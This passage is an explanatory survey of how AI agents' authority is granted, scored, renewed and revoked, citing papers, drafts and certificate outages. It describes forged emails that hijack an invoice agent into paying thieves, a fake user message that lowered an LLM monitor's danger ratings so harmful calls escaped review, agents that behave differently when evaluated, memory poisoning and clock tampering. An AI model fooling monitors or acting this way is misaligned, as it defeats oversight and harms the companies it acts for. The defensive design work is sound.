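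These rules also give an attacker a way to stop an agent from working. Suppose someone sends the company three emails containing hidden instructions to pay an unknown account, and the model follows each of them. The policy engine refuses all three payments, so no money is lost, but the score falls to 0.274 and the company can no longer pay its real suppliers. The attacker would choose when this happens, perhaps on the last day for paying wages, though arguably an agent so easily fooled should lose its authority.

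If the surrounding software misses a theft and labels the fraudulent payment as normal, the agent's score goes up. The formula also gives every normal outcome the same weight, so an agent earns as much trust for checking a balance as for correctly handling a difficult €5,000 invoice.

### Scores and fixed conditions

*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) combines an agent's trust, its stability and the risk of its situation into one weighted score, which maps to one of a few levels of authority. An agent moves up a level only after several consecutive readings that clear the boundary by a margin, but a sharp drop restricts it at once. The margin prevents an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between levels. Like AgentCap, the design lets one bad reading undo a long good record, which helps an attacker who wants the agent stopped.

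Additive penalties limit that damage. In *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026), a design for software that manages telecoms networks, a tool starts with 100 points and loses a weighted number for each kind of problem. In the paper's worked example, a faulty update makes a tool's recommendations deviate by 60% from their baseline. With a weight of 0.3, the tool loses 18 points. It loses another 10 for a drop in network performance, which leaves 72. The scoring is designed so that a single misconfiguration cannot reduce trust to zero. However, the weight of 0.3 also means that a tool can lose at most 30 points for deviation, so one whose recommendations had become useless could keep a score of 70.

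Adding up evidence lets strength in one respect make up for failure in another. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) replaces the sum with a set of hard conditions. Each condition returns yes, no or unknown, and the system permits an action only if every applicable condition returns yes. If a failed check is sent to a person, a qualified reviewer must resolve the failure or take responsibility under a recorded policy, and the system then evaluates all the conditions again before acting.

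AgentCap's seven conditions already work this way, but one of them is the trust score, in which 79 uneventful calls cancel out one attempted fraud.

### From evidence to claims and authority

A single score also reduces trust to one quantity, although an agent can be good at matching invoices and bad at recognising forged ones. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) instead proposes a framework in which evidence supports specific claims about an agent, and those claims determine which kinds of authority it may have.

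The framework applies two tests to each piece of evidence. Evidence is valid if it is still in force, for example because it has not expired. It is applicable if the present situation meets the conditions under which someone gathered it. Only evidence that passes both tests counts:

eligible evidence = evidence that is valid now and applicable to the current state

Suppose the invoice agent passed an evaluation on German and English invoices from established suppliers. The company then buys a firm in Brazil, and invoices in Portuguese start to arrive. The evaluation is still genuine and the agent has not changed, but the evaluation provides little evidence that the agent matches the new invoices reliably. The agent might therefore have to leave payments to Brazilian suppliers as drafts.

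The company's policy determines the agent's authority from the supported claims. This authority can cover which actions the agent may take, how much it may spend, which approvals it needs and how far it may act alone. The agent's principal, the person or organisation it acts for, sets a ceiling on this authority in advance. Good evidence can restore authority up to that ceiling but cannot raise it.

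Shajari also prefers this to a single trust score for deciding promotion. A trading agent might earn the right to trade small amounts of a few liquid shares but still be barred from borrowing or transferring funds. Success in a simulated market would be evidence about its strategy and its respect for limits, but much weaker evidence about real trading, where large orders move prices, some orders are only partly filled and losses are permanent.

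### Tests on a trading agent

Shajari built a prototype on AI Hedge Fund, an open-source trading project, and connected it to a simulated broker. The basic tests checked that the prototype refused anything outside the declared ceiling. It allowed an order for Nvidia shares, but blocked an options order and a new kind of derivative trade that nobody had authorised.

The most informative test changed only the market and kept the model, prompt, tools and credentials the same. The principal had set a ceiling of $30,000 per order, and in normal conditions the policy allowed the agent to place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered a state that the evaluation had not covered, the evidence was still valid but no longer applied. The limit fell to $1,000, live trading ended, and the agent could only propose simulated orders for others to release. The agent regained its earlier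 authority when the market returned to normal.

Replacing the model also reduced the agent's authority, because the evidence was about the old model. Changing a dashboard's colour theme had no effect. In another test, the prototype refused an order that it had approved before the agent's authority shrank.

Shajari also applied two policies to the same evidence about an unfamiliar market. The evidence no longer supported the claim that the agent could trade safely on its own. The cautious policy allowed simulated orders of up to $1,000, while the more tolerant one allowed the agent to keep trading live, without supervision, up to $5,000. Whoever wrote each policy decided how much the loss of support should limit the agent.

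These tests show only that the software follows its rules. Shajari, who has patent applications pending in this area, designed the framework, wrote the prototype and chose the scenarios. The prototype also received the change in the market as a direct input. In a real deployment, a monitor would have to detect the change, and the tests do not measure how often it would miss one or how late it would report one.

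The dashboard test has a similar weakness. The prototype ignored the new colour theme because nobody had listed it as a dependency of the evidence. It would presumably also ignore a dangerous change that the rule-writer had overlooked. Shajari acknowledges that the tests do not show that the list of dependencies is complete or that the claims predict acceptable trading.

A company might do as well with a simpler system, in which it issues short-lived tokens and lists by hand the events that should trigger a reassessment. Shajari says a fair study would include this comparison, among others, but has not yet made it. Until someone does, the framework's main value is its distinction between valid and applicable evidence, which an issuer can use without adopting the rest.

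### Credentials that carry identity or configuration

Some proposals put evidence of compliance into the credential. *Transaction-Bound Authorization Tokens for Software and AI Agents (SPT-Txn)* (Coetzee, 2026) defines a "Compliance Attestation Token", from which an agent derives narrower tokens for particular transactions. The document has no official standing; it is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards.

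The name "Compliance Attestation Token" is misleading, because the token mainly sets limits on what an agent may do and how many times it may delegate. Earlier versions of the draft called it a "Capability Acquisition Token". It can also carry a sealed record of an attestation, a signed statement from the computing infrastructure about which program is running. The draft recommends issuing tokens on the basis of such an attestation but doesn't require it, so a company could hold a valid token that contains no evidence of compliance.

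Coetzee writes that the attestation "establishes identity, not entitlement", so the issuer must still compare what the program requests with what the policy allows, and grant only the overlap. For the invoice agent, the attestation could show that the approved program is running on the company's own servers, but not that the payment logs are complete or that the agent has been paying the right people.

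The draft's rules on timing are more useful for renewal. An issuer must reject an attestation with no expiry date, and no token may outlast the attestation behind it. If the attestation expires at 10:20 and the agent asks for a one-hour token at 10:00, the issuer must refuse. An issuer may also require more recent evidence for riskier actions, such as an attestation less than 60 seconds old for a large payment.

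*Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) ties a certificate to an agent's tools. The certificate contains a hash computed from a list of every tool, with its version, its permissions and a hash of its code. Whenever the agent requests access, the verifier recomputes the hash from the agent's current tools. If the hashes differ, the agent gets no access until a person or organisation approves the new configuration. This deals with a case that Zhou argues existing systems miss, in which an agent approved for writing and testing code adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace and keeps its old credentials.

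The hash can reveal changes only to the data it was computed from. That data includes the source code for open-source tools, but for closed-source tools Zhou hashes only the public description (the name, version and interface). A vendor could rewrite a closed-source program without changing its description, and the certificate would still match.

Swapping the model also leaves the tool list unchanged. To detect a swap without special hardware, a verifier can rerun recorded inputs and compare the outputs. If n reruns all match, the rate at which the model diverges from the declared one is at most 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the chance of error that the verifier accepts. With α at 5%, 59 matching reruns bring that limit below 5%. But even an unchanged model may answer the same input differently. Zhou tested nine models from seven providers and found a 5.8-fold spread in how consistently they reproduced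 their outputs. A verifier has to tolerate more variation from the less consistent models, which makes a substitute harder to detect.

Zhou also leaves the agent's memory and conversations out of the hash, because they change with every interaction and would constantly invalidate the certificate. But a forged email could plant a false rule in the invoice agent's memory, such as "this supplier now uses a new bank", and the agent can then behave differently with the same tools. Shajari would treat a relevant change to memory as a reason to reconsider the old evidence. Someone would have to decide which changes are relevant, and the prototype has not been tried on agents that learn.

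### Stale evidence

An issuer can only judge past compliance. If it renews a token at 10:00 using a log report from 09:50, it knows only that the logs were complete at 09:50. The freshness rules in Coetzee's draft limit how old an attestation can be, and an issuer could apply them to other evidence too.

AgentCap's score has no term for time, so an agent that has been idle for three months returns with the same score. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026), which scores skills (packages of instructions and code that people add to agents), does lower scores over time. By default, it multiplies an unmaintained skill's score by e^(−0.01) each day. In the paper's simulation, an unmaintained skill that starts at 0.85 falls to 0.35 after 90 days and 0.14 after 180, while skills with weekly updates stay above 0.70. These figures result from the chosen formula and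 do not measure how fast real skills become unsafe. Weekly updates also show only that somebody is working on the skill, and that person could be an attacker who has taken over the project.

The age of evidence is only a rough guide to whether it still applies. An evaluation from last spring may still be sound if neither the agent nor its work has changed, but replacing the model makes even a day-old evaluation of little use. An issuer therefore needs an expiry date for each piece of evidence and a list of the changes that would make it irrelevant sooner. Neither helps when a change goes unnoticed, because the old evidence still looks recent and relevant.

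### Measures that miss what they stand for

Issuers use measures that are easy to record as proxies for good conduct. *KYA* (2026), a proposed trust layer for agents, gives the example of two agents that would score the same if judged on permissions alone, although one is idle and the other has tried to use a privileged tool fifty times in the past hour. *KYA* distinguishes them by also using signals from their behaviour. It bases its default weights on published work on governance, internal attack exercises and expert judgement, and does not claim they are the best. Nobody has yet calibrated them against records of real agents.

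Attackers can also manipulate behavioural signals that a language model produces. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a research deployment in which a model rated the danger of each tool call from 0 to 10, and any call rated 3 or higher waited for a person's decision. When the developers tested it by inserting a fake user message, the average rating of one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7. In 12 of 30 runs the rating fell below 3, so the action would have gone ahead without review. The rating model had the same weakness as the agent it monitored, because it read the same text that the attacker could write to.

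An evaluation can be unrepresentative without any manipulation. If the company tests its agent on last year's invoices, the agent may do well because last year's forgeries were crude. Shajari notes a harder case, in which an agent can tell an evaluation from real work and behaves differently in each. The framework has no test for this, and the evidence would overstate how well the agent behaves even though it was genuine, current and gathered in the right conditions.

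### False alarms

Misconduct is usually rare, so even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose one call in 1,000 is harmful, and a monitor catches 90% of the harmful calls but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. In 10,000 calls, the monitor would raise 9 correct alarms and about 100 false ones. If AgentCap treated each alarm as an anomaly, the agent's score would average about 0.75, which is too low for payments, even though 92% of the alarms were false.

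Hard conditions produce false alarms too. Suppose an issuer renews a token every hour and requires five conditions, each of which wrongly fails or returns no answer 0.5% of the time. That makes 120 checks a day. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful refusal in a day is 1 − 0.995¹²⁰, or about 45%. Staff who deal with a stopped agent nearly every other day will be tempted to remove the condition that fails most often, even if other conditions matter less.

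Separating misconduct from technical failure would help. Coetzee's draft requires the record of each refusal to show whether a check failed or a service needed for the check was unavailable. The agent loses access either way, but after an outage the issuer can try again a minute later and has no reason to count the refusal against the agent.

Attackers can cause false alarms on purpose, as with the three emails that got the invoice agent sandboxed. Shajari calls this an authority-denial attack and suggests several defences. A failed cryptographic check, such as one that detects an altered program, should end authority immediately, but odd behaviour should do so only if a second source confirms the problem. The issuer could also restrict only the affected actions, so that a problem with one supplier's emails would not stop payments to the others. None of these defences has been tested, and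 waiting for a second source gives a hijacked agent more time to act.

### Conditions that a token cannot express

Some conditions are hard to check because they were never written for a machine. A contract may oblige the company to pay a builder "on satisfactory completion". A token can require a completion record in the company's system, but software cannot easily judge whether the work is satisfactory. Bucci and Lu's *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft for the Decentralized Identity Foundation, describes this as a persistent problem. A credential may state that a system can perform some class of actions but omit the purposes, conditions and limits of the original permission. The system can then stay within its technical permission and still act against the wishes of whoever granted it.

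People who receive vague instructions can ask for an explanation, or decline to act until they get one. Bucci and Lu point out that automated systems work within the rules they have, so an ambiguity that an employee would have resolved may lead to an unintended action. Whoever turns a contract or a regulation into rules for an issuer therefore has to settle questions that the original text left open. The problem gets worse when a token passes between organisations, because the receiving system may get only some of the original conditions and allow more than the first organisation intended.

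An issuer can leave such a judgement to a person and check only that the person has made it. The company could require a surveyor's signed approval before the agent may pay the builder. The surveyor can consider circumstances the rules don't cover, and the company knows whom to ask if the work turns out to be poor. The issuer can verify the signature and its date, but it has to rely on the surveyor's judgement that the work is satisfactory.

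## How long a token should last

If the invoice agent gets a one-hour token at 10:00 and begins paying a thief at 10:05, the token keeps working until 11:00 unless someone revokes it. A shorter lifetime limits the damage but requires more renewals, so a compliant agent will more often have to stop because a renewal failed.

### Expiry as a lease

File systems had the same problem decades before AI agents did. *Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) defines a lease as a contract that gives its holder specified rights over property for a limited period. In the system it describes, a workstation keeps a copy of a file from a central server. For, say, ten seconds, the server blocks any change to the file that the workstation hasn't approved, so the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server each time. If the workstation crashes or loses its connection and can't approve a change,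 the server waits until the lease runs out and then allows it.

A lease, like a token that expires, ends without a message from either side, which makes crash recovery easier. Gray and Cheriton's server only has to store the length of the longest lease it has granted and wait that long after restarting. An issuer that has lost its records can likewise wait one full token lifetime, after which every old token will have expired.

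The Andrew file system in effect granted leases that never expired and relied on the server to notify workstations of changes. If a notice failed to arrive, a workstation could keep using an outdated copy until its next routine check, up to ten minutes later. Similarly, an agent with a permanent token could keep using it after a cancellation notice is lost, but the agent may have no routine check.

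Short leases turned out to add little server traffic compared with long ones. A workstation that reads a file R times a second under a lease of t seconds has to contact the server once for every 1 + Rt reads. Gray and Cheriton measured 0.864 reads a second. At that rate, a ten-second lease cut this traffic to about a tenth of what checking every read would require, and the server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with an unlimited lease. They measured one workstation recompiling software, so the exact figures don't carry over to AI agents, but the reasoning does. For an agent that makes five calls a second, a 30-second token replaces about 150 separate approvals with one, which removes more than 99% of the requests. Extending the token to an hour would remove less than another 1% of the original requests.

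*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) requires AI agents' tokens to expire. One "plane" of the architecture decides whether an agent may act, and the other four enforce the decision across networks, identities, the machines that run the agent, and data. If an agent needs authority for a long time, a controller grants it again at intervals, and each renewal appears in the audit record. With hourly tokens, for example, an agent that works all year would hold 8,760 tokens in turn instead of one annual token, and an attacker who took control of it could use its current permissions only until they expired. Tallam argues from the architecture's structure that its guarantees hold, but gives no formal proof, and has tested the core of the policy engine but not a complete system with live agents.

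### The price of a shorter lifetime

Suppose an issuer can't revoke tokens but notices misconduct in time to refuse the next renewal. If a token lasts for a time T and the misconduct begins when the token is u old, the agent keeps its authority for another T − u. The worst case is misconduct just after issue, when u is 0 and the agent has the full T left. If misconduct is equally likely at every moment, u averages T/2, and so does the time remaining. Disagreement between the issuer's clock and the gateway's, at most ε, can add to this:

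longest authority after misconduct = T + ε

average authority after misconduct = T/2, if the clocks agree

Each agent renews once per token lifetime T, so N agents need N/T renewals a second. The table shows this rate for 10,000 agents and the number of calls one misbehaving agent could still complete at five calls a second.

| Lifetime | Renewals per second, all agents | Calls after misconduct, worst case | Calls after misconduct, average |
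|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 333 | 150 | 75 |
| 1 hour | 2.8 | 18,000 | 9,000 |
| 1 day | 0.12 | 432,000 | 216,000 |

Halving a token's lifetime halves the exposure and doubles the number of renewals. A call budget would limit the number of calls however long the token lasts. AgentCap's payment tokens, for example, allow a single call.

Gathering the evidence for renewals takes much more work than signing the tokens. At AgentCap's speed, signing 333 tokens a second uses about 22 milliseconds of computing time each second, but an issuer that consults five other systems before each renewal would send them almost 1,700 queries a second. The load also comes in bursts if the company starts all its agents at 09:00, because they will all request new tokens at the same moments unless the tokens' lifetimes vary slightly.

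A short lifetime helps much less if the issuer is slow to notice misconduct. If detection takes time D and tokens last for time T, the agent keeps its authority for an average of D + T/2 after the misconduct. If an accountant finds fraudulent payments a day after they are made, that average is 24.5 hours with hourly tokens and 24 hours and 15 seconds with 30-second tokens. Reviewing payments twice a day would reduce it more than switching from hourly to 30-second tokens.

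### Renewing early to survive an outage

An agent that waits until its token expires before asking for a new one will have to stop if the issuer is unavailable at that moment, even briefly. Website operators face the same problem with certificates, the signed records that let a browser check that it has reached the right site. ISRG, the non-profit that runs the certificate service Let's Encrypt, considers it acceptable to renew a certificate about two thirds of the way through its lifetime.

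For tokens that last an hour, this means renewing after 40 minutes. If renewals are evenly spread, the agents' tokens are between 0 and 40 minutes old at any moment, and therefore have between 20 and 60 minutes left. An outage stops an agent only if its token expires before the issuer returns. For an outage of D minutes, where D is between 20 and 60, this gives:

share of agents stopped = (D − 20) / 40

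A 20-minute outage at the issuer stops no agents, because every token has at least 20 minutes left when it begins. A 40-minute outage stops the half whose tokens had less than 40 minutes left, for ten minutes on average. A 60-minute outage stops them all, for 20 minutes on average. With 30-second tokens renewed after 20 seconds, the first agents would stop after ten seconds and the last after 30, so restarting the issuer's server could stop every agent in the company.

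The simple formula leaves out the drawbacks of early renewal. Because agents replace their hourly tokens after 40 minutes, a misbehaving agent always has at least 20 minutes of authority left. Early renewal raises the average time left from 30 to 40 minutes, although the maximum is still 60. It also raises the renewal rate for 10,000 agents by half, from 2.8 to 4.2 a second.

Tokens with very short lifetimes may need to be renewed with a larger share of their lifetime left. Certbot, a program that renews certificates, normally renews them with a third of their lifetime left, but with half left if the lifetime is under ten days (Slashdot, *The EFF's 'Certbot' Now Supports Six-Day Certs*). Let's Encrypt's short certificates last 160 hours (McPherrin, 2026, *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available*). Renewing them halfway leaves 80 hours to repair a failed renewal, compared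 with about 53 if Certbot waited until a third remained.

### Failing closed and failing open

When a gateway can't complete a check, it can either stop the agent (failing closed) or let it continue (failing open). Two expired certificates illustrate the harm each choice can cause.

At 04:30 on 6 December 2018, a certificate expired in software that the equipment maker Ericsson had supplied to the British mobile network O2. The software failed, and O2's data services went down. According to *O2 network outage* (2019), a decision by the telecoms regulator Ofcom, the outage lasted almost 23 hours and affected 25 million of O2's own customers. Tech Monitor (2018) reported that the fault also affected other companies in an estimated 11 countries.

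O2 lost its service without anyone deciding that it should. Ericsson had written the certificate into the software, and O2 didn't know that the certificate's expiry posed a risk. O2's incident team was at work within 20 minutes, but finding a fix took about 12 hours. O2 then restored service in stages to avoid overloading the network, and this staged restoration also affected some calls and texts. A token issuer returning from a long outage faces a similar risk of overload, because all the stopped agents will request tokens at once. Ofcom concluded that O2 had taken all appropriate steps, and that O2's tests of new software were not designed to find an error of this kind.

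An expired certificate had the opposite effect at Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. One of Equifax's devices decrypted network traffic so that security software could inspect it. When the device's certificate expired, the device was set by default to let traffic through uninspected. Attackers entered through a known software flaw in May 2017 and stole data for 76 days. The House Oversight Committee (2018) found that they sent 9,000 queries to 48 databases and located unencrypted personal data 265 times. Equifax renewed the certificate on 29 July, and an administrator recognised signs of the intrusion once inspection resumed.

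The official accounts disagree about how long the inspection had been off. According to *Data Protection*, a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), the certificate had expired about ten months before the breach, but the House committee gives 19 months. Even if both periods end in July 2017, GAO's figure comes to only about a year. The committee's summary of its findings, *Committee Releases Report Revealing New Information on Equifax Data Breach* (2018), adds that Equifax had let more than 300 certificates expire, including 79 for monitoring business-critical domains.

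O2 noticed its failure almost immediately because customers lost service, whereas Equifax's systems kept working, so nobody had a reason to look. Two well-known cases can't show how often either kind of failure happens, but they show why failing open is harder to detect. Tallam makes failing closed the default, so an action doesn't go ahead if a required check can't be completed.

Monitoring systems also depend on credentials that can expire. If the program that watches the invoice agent loses access to the payment records, and the issuer takes the absence of alarms as evidence of good conduct, the issuer will keep renewing the token of an agent that nobody is watching. To prevent this, the issuer could require a recent signed message confirming that the monitor has read the latest payments.

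The right choice also depends on the agent's job. An agent that sends payments should usually stop when a check fails, because the company can pay most invoices a few hours late. But stopping an agent that blocks suspicious payments could leave the company unprotected, as the expired certificate did at Equifax. The company could let that agent continue, or hold all payments until it returns. Tallam lets low-stakes actions go ahead before the slower checks finish if the system can undo them afterwards.

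### Grace periods

A company worried about outages may let its gateways accept expired tokens for a while when they can't reach the issuer. With hourly tokens renewed after 40 minutes, a 20-minute grace period would let every agent keep working through a 40-minute outage, and an outage would have to last 80 minutes to stop them all. The longest an agent could keep its authority after misconduct would also rise from 60 to 80 minutes. An 80-minute token renewed after 40 minutes would have the same effect during an outage.

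A grace period could still be better than a longer token, because it applies only when the issuer is unreachable. The gateway then has to tell an outage from a refusal. The issuer can sign its refusals and send them to the gateway, which would end the agent's authority at once. But an attacker who can block that connection can make a refusal look like an outage and gain the extra 20 minutes. The company should therefore assume that a hijacked agent will have the full 80 minutes.

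Reducing the agent's authority during the grace period would limit the harm. The gateway might let the invoice agent pay up to €500 to suppliers it had paid in the past month, but require it to leave everything else as drafts. The gateway would also need to allow only one grace period per token, since otherwise a long outage would turn a temporary permission into a permanent one.

### Wrong clocks and altered clocks

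The limits on authority hold only if the clocks are roughly accurate. Gray and Cheriton found that leases fail when the server's clock runs fast or the workstation's runs slow, while the opposite errors only cause extra traffic. Tokens follow the same pattern. A token stays valid five minutes too long if the issuer sets its expiry time by a clock that is five minutes fast, or if the gateway checks it against a clock that is five minutes slow.

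A gateway can allow for known errors by treating tokens as expired slightly early. Gray and Cheriton's workstations similarly shorten each lease by the time it takes to arrive plus an allowance for clock error. The allowance matters most for short lifetimes. Subtracting ten seconds shortens a 30-second token by a third but a one-hour token by less than 0.3%.

They also suggest stating the lease's length as a duration. The two clocks then have to run at nearly the same speed, but they don't have to show the same time. This would work for a token only if the issuer sent it directly to the gateway. If the agent delivered the token, it could delay the start of the countdown by holding the token back.

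Deliberate tampering with the clock is more serious than ordinary error, because an attacker who sets the gateway's clock back by a month could make every token that expired during that month valid again. An agent with administrator rights on the machine that runs its gateway could do this itself. The gateway therefore needs a clock that the agent can't change. It can also record the latest time its clock has shown and reject any earlier time.

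Gray and Cheriton note that timestamps in messages reveal faulty clocks quickly. AgentCap's tokens include their time of issue, so a gateway that receives a token issued at 10:00 when its own clock shows 09:00 can tell that one of the clocks is wrong. But if the issuer stops renewing tokens for every agent behind a gateway, no fresh timestamps arrive, and an altered clock could go unnoticed just when the issuer is trying to end the agents' authority.

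### Work that outlasts its token

Suppose the invoice agent begins a 90-minute payment run with a token that lasts an hour. If renewal fails, the agent will stop partway through, perhaps after sending a payment but before entering it in the ledger. A token that lasted longer would avoid the interruption but give a hijacked agent more time to act. The company could instead divide the run into small steps, each of which either finishes or has no effect, and have the agent record its progress after every step.

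Zhu and Cai distinguish a task record, which lets an agent resume its work, from authority that lasts over time. The record should not carry any authority. An agent that restarts on Monday may know which invoices remain, but it should still need a new token to pay them. The issuer could also give it a separate, longer-lived token that permits only the matching ledger entries, so that it can put its records in order after losing the right to pay.

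In Tallam's architecture, a delegated permission may not have a longer lifetime than the original, and an agent can use a permission only while every grant in the chain remains valid. If the invoice agent starts a helper at 10:56 and its own token expires at 11:00, the helper has four minutes, even if it was meant to work for ten. To continue after that, the helper needs a new delegation based on the invoice agent's next token.

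A gateway that checks only at the start of a call can also let a long operation run past the token's expiry. An agent might start a six-hour data export one minute before its token expires. To prevent this, the gateway would have to check again during the export, or refuse operations that can't finish in the time left.

Physical systems raise a harder problem, because refusing the next command may leave a machine in a dangerous state. A drone can't stop safely in mid-air by ignoring all instructions, and a reactor may overheat if an agent loses control of it during an experiment. Zhu and Cai point out that the consequences of physical actions can't always be undone. They also describe a common driver layer, which Anthropic previewed in August 2026, that could let agents find and operate many kinds of programmable device. With such a layer, the problem may soon extend well beyond specialised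 robots.

One solution is to require a token for hazardous actions but not for a fixed routine that makes the system safe. Suppose a laboratory agent heats a mixture for 90 minutes, and the mixture then needs 20 minutes to cool. A local controller, separate from the agent, could turn off the heat and run the cooling system as soon as the token expired. Without such a controller, the agent shouldn't begin unless its token covers all 110 minutes, with some time to spare.

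The emergency routine must be narrow, because anything the machine can do without a token is ambient authority. "Turn off the heat and cool to 20 degrees" is much safer than "take any action needed to protect the laboratory". Engineers also have to decide what counts as safe for each machine. A delivery robot can usually brake and wait safely, but not on a railway crossing.

### When renewal stops being a decision

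Short lifetimes encourage automation. Let's Encrypt's *Certificate Lifetime Rationale and Plans* says its certificates last 90 days by default and the maximum will fall to 45 days by February 2028, before an industry limit of 47 days takes effect in March 2029. ISRG, which runs Let's Encrypt, advises against renewing by hand because shorter lifetimes would require people to do it more often. More than 31 million websites use Certbot, which obtains new certificates automatically, so the sites' owners no longer decide whether to renew.

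Automatic renewal can still include a real check. McPherrin notes that shorter lifetimes require more frequent validation, in which Let's Encrypt tests whether the applicant controls the website's address. But Let's Encrypt doesn't test whether the website is honest, so a fraudulent shop can renew its certificate as easily as a bank. Tallam's rule has a similar limitation, because a script that checks nothing can still log every renewal.

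People could not make all these renewal decisions. If a reviewer needs five minutes for each renewal, 10,000 agents with hourly tokens would require 20,000 hours of review a day, or 2,500 people working eight-hour shifts. Daily tokens would still require about 104 people. The shorter the lifetime, the more the company depends on conditions that software can check, even when a person would be better at judging whether the agent should continue.

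A company can combine the two by having a manager approve each agent for a week and letting software issue hourly tokens within that week. The software would refuse to renew a token if the payment logs were incomplete, and it couldn't issue one that outlasted the manager's approval. Reviewing 10,000 agents weekly would occupy about 15 people, or fewer if they reviewed identical agents together. The weekly approvals may also become routine, especially if refusing one means finding staff to do the agent's work.

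The record of refusals can show whether the automatic checks are working. With the five imperfect conditions from the earlier example, 10,000 agents on hourly tokens would produce about 5,900 wrongful refusals a day, so an issuer that refuses nothing for a month probably isn't checking those conditions. The company can also test the issuer by running a harmless agent with deliberately incomplete logs. If the issuer gives that agent a new token, it could also give one to a real agent whose logs had stopped arriving.

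## Cancelling tokens early and in chains of agents

If the invoice agent starts paying a thief at 10:05 with a token that lasts until 11:00, the company can revoke the token early. The revocation has to reach every gateway, because the token's signature remains valid until 11:00 even after the token is revoked.

### How gateways learn of a cancellation

One method is a revocation list. The issuer publishes a signed list of cancelled tokens, and each gateway downloads it at regular intervals. A gateway that downloads the list every ten seconds may accept a cancelled token for up to ten seconds. The issuer can remove tokens from the list once they would have expired anyway, so short token lifetimes keep the list short.

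With an online status check, the gateway instead checks the token with the issuer before each call. Cancellation then takes effect almost immediately, but 10,000 agents making five calls a second would generate 50,000 checks a second, compared with 2.8 renewals a second for hourly tokens. The gateway must also either allow calls (fail open) or block them (fail closed) when the issuer doesn't respond.

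The issuer can also push a message to the gateways when it cancels a token. The Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), a specification from the OpenID Foundation, defines standard events for this, such as "session revoked". A companion specification, the Shared Signals Framework, covers delivery, either by pushing events to a receiver or by letting the receiver poll for them. Pushing causes little traffic, but nothing alerts a gateway when it has missed a message.

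*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) compared simplified models of these methods on the same simulated traffic to 1,000 gateways. In the results below, the operator had blocked the normal path for cancellations to a fifth of the gateways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Pushed event, as in CAEP | 80% of gateways received the cancellation |
| Revocation list, fetched every 10 seconds | 80% received it, at a cost of 750,000 bytes per gateway |
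| Online check, failing closed | 20% loss of availability and 600 messages per gateway |
| Signed log, polled every 10 seconds | All received it; about 51 calls per gateway got through first, with 6 messages |
| Pushed event, with repair through other gateways and a readable log | All received it; about 0.9 calls per gateway got through first, with 8 messages |

The last method looks best, but it only narrowly met the preset limit of 8.1 messages per gateway. When the operator blocked the path to half the gateways, the method needed 9.5 messages and exceeded the limit, although it still let through fewer than two calls per gateway. The models also include only selected features of each method, so the figures are weak evidence of how particular products would perform.

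### How much time a cancellation saves

Let L be the token's remaining lifetime when the misconduct begins, D the time until someone detects it, and P the time the cancellation takes to reach the gateways. The agent can misuse that token for

remaining exposure = min(L, D + P)

In the example, L is 55 minutes. If the company detects the theft after ten minutes and the cancellation takes one minute to spread, the agent loses its authority at 10:16, after 11 minutes. If the token had only three minutes left, it would expire first, but an issuer that hadn't yet noticed the theft would probably renew it. Allowing for such renewals, the agent keeps its authority for

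D + min(lifetime left at detection, P)

With hourly tokens, this averages about 11 minutes, compared with 40 if the company could only withhold the next renewal. With 30-second tokens, the average is 10 minutes and 15 seconds whether or not the company cancels the token, because it expires before the cancellation arrives. If an accountant finds the theft a day later, cancelling an hourly token takes only about 29 minutes off a total of 24.5 hours.

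Traps can help detect misbehaving agents sooner. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that offers agents a false credential, which no legitimate task requires, and revokes the access of any agent that uses it. In one test with a group of attacking agents, three used the credential, 39, 54 and 59 seconds after the gateway served it. The gateway revoked each agent's access on first use, so these delays reflect how long the agents took to use the credential. It denied the three agents' 58 later requests, while the other agents kept their access.

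The same series of tests produced a false alarm. A legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions, but it found the "leaked" credential on a debugging page, used that instead and lost its access. A trap would also miss an invoice agent that uses its genuine token to pay a thief.

### Passing authority down a chain

Revocation becomes more complicated when agents pass authority to other agents. In AgentCap, an agent can derive a token for another agent in the same session if the new token follows this rule:

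- The action and the resource stay the same.
- The call budget is no larger.
- The expiry is no later.
- The depth, which is the number of further delegations allowed, is strictly smaller.

The depth falls at every step, so no chain can continue forever. Suppose the invoice agent hands part of a backlog to a second agent, which starts a helper for payments in foreign currency.

| Token | Holder | Issued by | Budget | Expires | Depth |
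|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invoice agent | Policy engine | 20 payments | 11:00 | 2 |
| 2 | Backlog agent | Invoice agent | 10 payments | 10:45 | 1 |
| 3 | Currency helper | Backlog agent | 4 payments | 10:30 | 0 |

When the helper requests a payment, the gateway works back from token 3 to token 1. At each step it checks the signature, compares the limits with those of the token above, and checks for revocation. It repeats these checks for every call. Suresh and Gao measured a median time of 0.15 milliseconds for a three-level chain.

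If the company cancels token 2 at 10:15, the backlog agent can no longer pay anyone. Neither can the currency helper, even though nobody has cancelled token 3, because the gateway finds a cancelled token above it. The invoice agent keeps its authority. If the company still needs the helper, the invoice agent can give it a new token directly, as long as the policy allows that delegation.

The helper loses its authority but keeps running as an orphan, and it may go on retrying its payments or use tokens it received from elsewhere. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), which sets out requirements and tests for the software that runs agents, therefore requires an agent's helpers to stop when the agent stops and to report who stopped them.

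### Chains without a central record

AgentCap's gateway needs a record of which tokens the issuer has cancelled. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), an Internet-Draft whose first version expired on 17 September 2026, proposes letting an agent derive a narrower token offline. The gateway can verify the whole chain of tokens without contacting anyone, using only the original issuer's public key, and the issuer doesn't have to track the derived tokens.

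The draft also allows finer limits than AgentCap's rule does. In one of its examples, an agent holds a one-hour token that lets it delegate two tools but not use them. One tool searches an index, and the other reads any file in a folder. The agent passes on a token that lets another agent read a single file for half an hour, without the right to search.

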